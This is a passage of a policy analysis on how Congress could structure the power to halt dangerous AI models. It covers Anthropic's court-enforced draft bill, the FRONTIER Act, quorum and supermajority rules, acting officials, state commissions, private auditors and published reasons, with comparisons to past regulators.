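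Anthropic's draft bill became public in mid-October, when Politico obtained it. The fullest account is Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relays Politico's report. Under the draft, the government could block a model only for an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries or more than $1 billion of damage, the same scale that the FRONTIER Act uses. Commerce Department officials would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to stop the model, and no other agency could act on its own.

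Federal judges serve for life unless Congress impeaches them, so this draft gives the final decision to better-protected officials than any of the bills do. But only the Commerce Department could bring a case before them, and the President can dismiss its Secretary. A judge could refuse if the President tried to harm a company without evidence, but could not intervene if he protected a dangerous company by making sure the Department never applied.

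An invented example illustrates how much the application matters. If a Secretary under pressure applied for 40 percent of justified halts and judges granted 90 percent of those applications, 36 percent of justified halts would happen. Perfect judges would raise this only to 40 percent, while a Secretary who applied for 80 percent would raise it to 72 percent with the original judges.

Federal judges can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if the emergency requires it, and such an order normally lasts up to 14 days. Anthropic had not published the full text of its draft bill by 23 October (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*), so it was unclear whether the bill would allow such orders. Neely, a technology consultant, expected the bill's value to depend on its details, including the burden of proof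 and the meaning of "imminent". He gave the company credit for proposing a test that a court could enforce, but warned that regulated companies tend to write tests they can pass.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in the design, since it lost its main product on a Friday evening without a hearing. Under its draft, Lutnick would have had to show a judge in June that a jailbreak threatened more than 50 lives or $1 billion, and he might well have lost. The same clause would also slow the government down when the danger was real. Safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and argued that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

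A company spokesperson had earlier told AFP that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" and require independent evaluation of the most powerful models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. His comparison seems right on emergency powers, since under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards.

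The draft would also override some state laws. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had opposed this unless Congress first passed a strong enough federal law. Anthropic can argue that its own bill is such a law, but a single federal Secretary would control every application, so the states would be giving up their rules in exchange for a power that might go unused. An evaluator's fee could not depend on the result, but an evaluator paid by a developer could still hope to be hired again the next year.

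### Prospects for 2027

Every bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. On 23 July the FRONTIER Act went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after that. A Senate bill seemed closer to a vote. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was working on it with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, and Semafor judged it the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which is narrower than the FRONTIER Act. Disagreements with Anthropic then put the senators' agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by the financial news service Newsquawk. If that report is accurate, a company that the bill would regulate had enough influence to delay it,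 and an official with the power to halt models would face the same kind of pressure.

Trump can veto any of these bills until he leaves office in January 2029. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Truthout reports that he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A President who believes that is more likely to sign a law that leaves the decision with his own Secretary than one that creates officials he cannot dismiss. Even the FRONTIER Act might be too much for him, because it would bar him from using any other route to restrict a model over catastrophic risk. If Congress passes nothing, the next Secretary of Commerce can still try what Lutnick did in June, with no deadline, no published finding and very little risk of a judge examining the evidence.

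## What the cases share, and what can stand in for removal protection

Every official who could order a halt under the 2026 proposals, except the judges in Anthropic's draft, can be removed by the President at will. Older regulators had more formal protection from removal. The table compares that protection with what happened when a government wanted something from them.

| Body | Term | Removal rule | Source of money | What it can stop | What happened under pressure |
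|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | 7 years | For cause until June 2026, now at will | Yearly budget, partly covered by fees | A company's unfair or deceptive practice | Trump dismissed Slaughter, who lost in the Supreme Court |
| National Labor Relations Board | 5 years | For-cause clause that the D.C. Circuit held invalid | Yearly budget | An unfair labor practice | One dismissal left it without a quorum for most of 2025 |
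| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 5 years | For-cause clause that probably no longer holds | Yearly budget, mostly repaid by industry | A reactor | Trump dismissed Hanson by email |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 5 years | At will since 2020 | Federal Reserve, if the director asks | A lender's unlawful practice | Its acting director stopped asking until a judge ruled against him |
| Federal Reserve governors | 14 years | For cause, after notice and a hearing | Interest on its securities, and fees | A bank's unsafe practices | Cook has stayed in office under a court order |
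| Latvia's central bank governor | At least 5 years | Only for serious misconduct or no longer meeting the job's conditions | The bank's own income | No company, but he helps set interest rates | Latvia barred him from work for a year, until EU judges annulled the ban |
| Hungary's data protection supervisor | 6 years | Two-thirds of parliament, for listed reasons | State budget | Unlawful use of personal data | A new constitution ended his term, and a ruling in his favor did not restore it |
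| Italy's data protection authority | 7 years, once only | Only for serious misconduct or no longer meeting the job's conditions | Separate public budget | A company's use of personal data in Italy | Its members kept their order against ChatGPT until OpenAI made changes |
| EU AI Office | None fixed | The Commission can transfer or retire its head | Commission's budget | A model's sale in the EU, through the Commission | No open conflict so far |
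| UK competition authority's chair | Up to 5 years | Incapacity or misbehavior | Yearly public budget | A merger | He stepped down early when ministers wanted someone else |

### How governments got their way

Dismissal worked fastest. Hanson lost his post at the nuclear regulator through a single email, and President Erdoğan dismissed three Turkish central bank governors in 20 months.

Governments often got their way without a formal dismissal, as with the British competition chair and the CFPB's money. Vacancies can also stop a body from acting. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) lists 15 federal commissions that lacked a quorum for at least a month between January and early October 2025. Dismissals caused eight of those losses, resignations and expired terms caused six, and one board has never had enough members to meet since Congress created it. The Merit Systems Protection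 Board had no quorum from 2017 to 2022 because the Senate was slow to confirm two Presidents' nominees, and by the end 3,800 cases were waiting.

Court protection mostly came too late to matter. Cook is the exception, because a judge ruled 15 days after Trump's letter and kept her in her seat.

These cases probably make independence look weaker than it is, because a regulator who quietly refuses a minister and keeps her job rarely makes the news. Still, they suggest that a substitute for removal protection is most useful if it takes effect the day an official leaves, without a lawsuit.

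### A halt ordered by a judge

Anthropic's draft would have a federal district judge decide each halt. *Slaughter* does not affect these judges' life tenure, but the President would control the applications for a halt.

Congress could let others apply too, as it does in antitrust law. In July 2019 the Justice Department settled its objections to the merger of the phone companies T-Mobile and Sprint. Several states had already sued under the same federal law, and they went to trial without the department. The companies won, but a judge had still heard the case after the federal government settled. A state attorney general who sued an AI developer would have to show that the model threatened her state. The developer would probably argue, citing *Slaughter*, that only the President's officials may enforce federal law, although Congress has let states enforce federal consumer statutes for decades.

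A specialist tribunal outside the ordinary courts, like the Tax Court, would be riskier. The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026) asks whether such bodies are now "dead" as independent arbiters, a question Roberts left open. Congress could gain expertise more safely by assigning the cases to a few existing judges. It did this with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews requests for secret surveillance. The Chief Justice picks 11 sitting district judges, who serve on it for up to seven years and remain judges for life.

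Companies can also challenge a halt after an agency orders it, and they may win more often than before. Joseph Kelliher, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, predicts this in Notice & Comment's *Implications of Trump v. Slaughter for the Integrity of Future Federal Commission Decisionmaking*. He notes that the Environmental Protection Agency, whose head the President could always dismiss, loses in court much more often than his old commission. He blames politicized decisions and expects commissions under White House control to make more of them.

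That helps a company facing an unfounded halt, but not people who think a halt is overdue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court established a presumption against judicial review of an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Congress can override that presumption for AI by stating in the statute when the Secretary must act.

### Quorum and voting rules

Congress can still decide how many members a commission needs in order to act. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies.

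The statute should state the commission's quorum. Almost half of the 76 commissions that Bednar and Phillips studied have no quorum or voting rule in their founding laws, and lawyers disagree about which rule then applies. Bednar and Phillips read the common law as requiring a majority of all seats, including vacant ones, while Kelliher reads it as requiring a majority of the members in office, which would make a lone commissioner a quorum. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which Congress designed for five members, has run with one for more than a year. If an AI commission's statute sets no quorum, one loyal official could end up exercising the whole commission's powers.

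Phillips proposes a stronger rule in The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Broke Independent Agencies*, under which a commission could act only while it had both Democratic and Republican members who were free to take part. The President could still dismiss the minority members, but the commission could not then act until the Senate confirmed replacements. Phillips calls this a speed bump, and he thinks it would survive *Slaughter* because it does not protect any member from removal.

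The wording would need care. The clause he drafted with Bednar requires only that members come "from different political parties", so a President could satisfy it with a Libertarian. Kelliher also warns of the "midnight conversion", in which a lifelong party member changes affiliation just before nomination. Naming the two parties would solve the first problem but not the second. The condition that minority members be free to take part would also let a company stop the commission from acting by finding a conflict of interest in the past of the commission's only Democrat.

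Both sides of a lawsuit over such rules could cite the President's duty to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Before *Slaughter*, Bednar and Phillips argued that this duty forbids a President to destroy a quorum by dismissing members, because nobody could then execute the law. Kelliher thinks a President could use the same duty to attack the quorum rule, since it disables an agency when he removes members. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) also expects challenges to fixed terms, holdover clauses and party balance. A plain quorum of three looks fairly safe, but a party-balance rule is much more open to challenge because it restricts whom the President can usefully appoint.

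A valid quorum rule stops a commission with too few members from acting, but whether the company must also stop depends on what the law allows in the meantime. Without a quorum, the Federal Election Commission cannot penalize campaigns that break finance rules, so those campaigns carry on. When the Federal Communications Commission lacks a quorum, large mergers that need its approval are likely to wait. The table applies this difference to the hypothetical five-member AI commission, with a quorum of three.

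| State of the commission | If work may continue until it orders a halt | If work needs its approval first |
|---|---|---|
| Two members left | No halt, and a 90-day order runs out | No approval, so the company waits |
| Four members, who split two to two | No halt | No approval |
| Three members in favor, but the law requires four votes | No halt | No approval |
| One member left, and no quorum rule | One person can halt the model or let it run | One person can approve the model or refuse |

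A supermajority rule has the same two-way effect. On a five-member commission with no more than three members from one party, requiring four votes means that someone outside the President's party must agree. Suppose a dangerous model comes before the commission, and each member independently has a 60 percent chance of recognizing the danger. The commission fails to halt the model 32 percent of the time if a halt takes three votes, and 66 percent of the time if it takes four. But if the model needs approval, raising the requirement from three votes to four cuts its chance of getting through from 32 percent to 9. The higher requirement also blocks more safe models. If each member has an 80 percent chance of approving a safe model, the commission wrongly refuses 26 percent of them instead of 6.

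Congress could also let three members impose a halt and keep it in force until four voted to lift it. A President would then have little reason to dismiss the members behind a halt, because no one could end it until the Senate confirmed new members. But if the halt was a mistake, the company might wait months for a commission able to correct it. Bednar and Phillips suggest letting people whose cases are stuck before a commission that cannot act go straight to an ordinary federal court, and an AI statute could let the company do that.

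### Senate confirmation and acting officials

A President who dismisses a commissioner generally cannot install a temporary replacement, because the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which governs acting officials, excludes the members of most commissions, as Bednar and Phillips explain. In a department, he can usually name an acting head at once, for 210 days or longer while a nomination is pending, which is enough time for two successive 90-day halt orders to expire.

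Congress could let only the office's own career deputy act as head, and bar an acting head from lifting a halt. Congress has limited the President's choice of acting officials before. In 2017 the Supreme Court enforced a provision of the Vacancies Act that barred President Obama's acting general counsel at the labor board from staying in the role once Obama had nominated him for the permanent job. The ban on lifting a halt would be more open to challenge, because it would limit the President's control over how his subordinate carries out the law.

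The Senate is an unreliable check when the President's party controls it, because confirmation takes only a simple majority. According to Kelliher in Notice & Comment, the Senate gains real leverage under divided government, when it can refuse to confirm the President's nominees unless he pairs them with nominees from the other party. Even then, the President can dismiss anyone it confirms.

Holdover clauses help when the Senate is slow to confirm new members, but in few other situations. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises the Energy Department on nuclear safety, has the clause that Bednar and Phillips recommend as a model. The clause lets members stay past the end of their terms for as long as the board needs them for a quorum. The board still lost its quorum in January 2025, when a member resigned.

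### Officials whom someone else appoints

Congress could give the technical judgment to an inferior officer, such as a chief tester whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints and may dismiss only for cause. *United States v. Perkins* still supports this, but Chemerinsky argues in *A President Unbound* that *Slaughter* effectively overruled *Morrison v. Olson*, which had upheld such protection for a prosecutor.

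The tester's decisions could not be final either. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court found that certain patent judges had too much final authority for inferior officers, and it gave their Senate-confirmed director the power to review their decisions. The Secretary would therefore need the power to overrule the tester, though Congress could require him to do so in writing.

The remaining obstacle is finding someone willing to do the firing. In October 1973, President Nixon wanted to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, whom only the Attorney General could remove. Attorney General Elliot Richardson resigned rather than do it, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Robert Bork, the Solicitor General, dismissed Cox that evening. Public anger forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. A President today might claim the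 power to dismiss the tester himself, in which case he would not need a willing Attorney General or Secretary.

### Findings from the legislative branch

In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court said that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) limits what such agencies may do. A 1985 deficit-reduction law required the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, to calculate how much to cut from each program, and required the President to order those cuts. Congress could remove the Comptroller General for listed causes by joint resolution. It had never done so, but the Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the law, and that deciding on the cuts counted as executing it.

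Congress's own AI testing office would fall on the wrong side of this line if its findings obliged the Secretary to halt a model.

The 1985 law provided that if courts struck down the Comptroller General's role, a committee would send the cuts to Congress for an ordinary vote. The Court relied on that provision when it struck down the Comptroller General's power and left the removal rule in place, the opposite of what it did in *Seila Law*. An AI statute could say that if a court strikes down the commissioners' protection, the power to order a halt passes to a district judge. That would give companies less reason to attack the protection than a clause that ended the power.

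A legislative office would depend on Congress for money. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology from 1972 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

### State commissions

Article II does not apply to the states. California's constitution gives its five utility commissioners staggered six-year terms. Only the legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote of each house, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption. A state could protect AI commissioners in the same way and let them bar a dangerous model from sale. States have started with more limited measures. Wilf-Townsend reports in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (2026) that Illinois now requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices and that Connecticut has a pilot program for approving private verifiers.

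A state ban on sales would have some support in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all of those pigs were raised in other states. A state would find it much harder to defend stopping a training run in another state's data center.

Congress can override state law, and Bednar and Phillips describe the harm this can do when a federal agency loses its quorum. Federal labor law displaces state law on the same disputes, so when the labor board cannot act, workers and employers have nowhere else to take them. The public would be in a similar position if Congress displaced the states' AI safety rules and the Secretary never acted. Congress could prevent this by suspending the override whenever the federal office has no quorum or no confirmed head.

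### Industry regulators and private auditors

American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit corporation that writes rules for its member firms, inspects and fines them, and can expel them. The firms fund it, and the President appoints none of its directors. The SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. A similar body for AI could pay engineers industry salaries.

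A private body would struggle to order an immediate halt. The Constitution limits how much authority the government may delegate to private organizations, and in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If a federal agency has to approve each halt first, the decision is again up to officials whom the President can dismiss.

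Private auditors would have a smaller role, which makes them easier to defend in court. Wilf-Townsend thinks complete independence from the government is neither possible nor desirable, but he argues that an auditor whom no official can abruptly fire would be a partial buffer. An auditor could also have helped the public judge the dispute over Fable 5 in June.

He admits that whoever pays the auditor may shape the audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and her co-authors found that auditors systematically underreported pollution when the polluting firms chose and paid them. Randomly assigning auditors, paying them fixed fees from a common pool and monitoring them better made the reports more accurate, and pollution fell. Under Anthropic's draft, developers might pay their own evaluators, so paying evaluators from a common pool would be a clear improvement.

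### An international body

Governments can together dismiss the head of an international agency, though no President can do it alone. In April 2002, at the urging of the United States, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to remove its director-general, José Bustani, whom they had re-elected two years earlier. American officials accused him of mismanagement. He said he was removed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have opened the country to the organization's inspectors. A tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful in July 2003 and awarded him compensation, but he did not return to the post.

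An international AI body would also need Congress's help to stop an American company. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind American courts without a law to enforce it. Congress could pass a law to enforce the AI body's orders, but federal officials would probably have to carry it out.

### Published reasons and notice to Congress

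Federal law already requires the President to give Congress 30 days' notice, with detailed reasons, before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them without notice. In September, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law but refused to reinstate the eight who had sued, partly because he could give the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

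A notice rule for AI officials therefore needs a consequence. Congress could provide that if the President dismisses an official who voted for a halt, nobody may lift the halt until 30 days after Congress receives the reasons. This would delay the President's new appointees from lifting the halt without keeping anyone in office, so it should be easier to defend than removal protection.

The same idea works for decisions. A Secretary who received a warning from a tester or an auditor could be required to publish, within a week, his reasons for leaving the model running. Some warnings would contain military secrets or instructions that criminals could use, and he could cite these to avoid publishing a weak reason. Giving his full reasons to a few members of Congress would limit the problem.

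### The case for leaving the power with the President

A Secretary can move quickly, and a department nearly always has someone in charge. Lutnick acted against Anthropic three days after it released Fable 5, while a commission one member short of a quorum could not have acted. Voters also know whom to blame for the decision, and the President receives the intelligence agencies' reports and is responsible for relations with China, both of which bear on whether to stop an American company.

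Supporters can add that regulators were never very independent. *Commission Chairs* (Phillips, 2022) found that Presidents influence commissions heavily by choosing who leads them. Unlike the supporters, Phillips concludes that removal protections were therefore compatible with presidential control. *SCOTUS killed the independent agency*, in Transformer, goes further than most in calling the ruling an opportunity for AI oversight.

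The best replies to this argument leave the President in charge and help voters judge his choices, through published reasons, independent findings and a tester whom the Secretary can overrule only in writing. Review by a judge addresses a different worry, that the President will use a halt to punish a company. Two-party quorums and supermajority rules are poor replies, because one minority-party commissioner could block a decision that the President would still have to answer for. State commissions, which answer to a different set of voters, and private regulators, which answer to none, are also poor replies.

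None of these devices can make a reluctant President order a halt. Congress could remove the need for his order by requiring approval before a company trains or releases a model above a certain capability, and voters could hold Congress responsible for that choice. The President could still appoint people who approved everything, and a judge could review those approvals only if the statute let someone other than the developer and the government sue.
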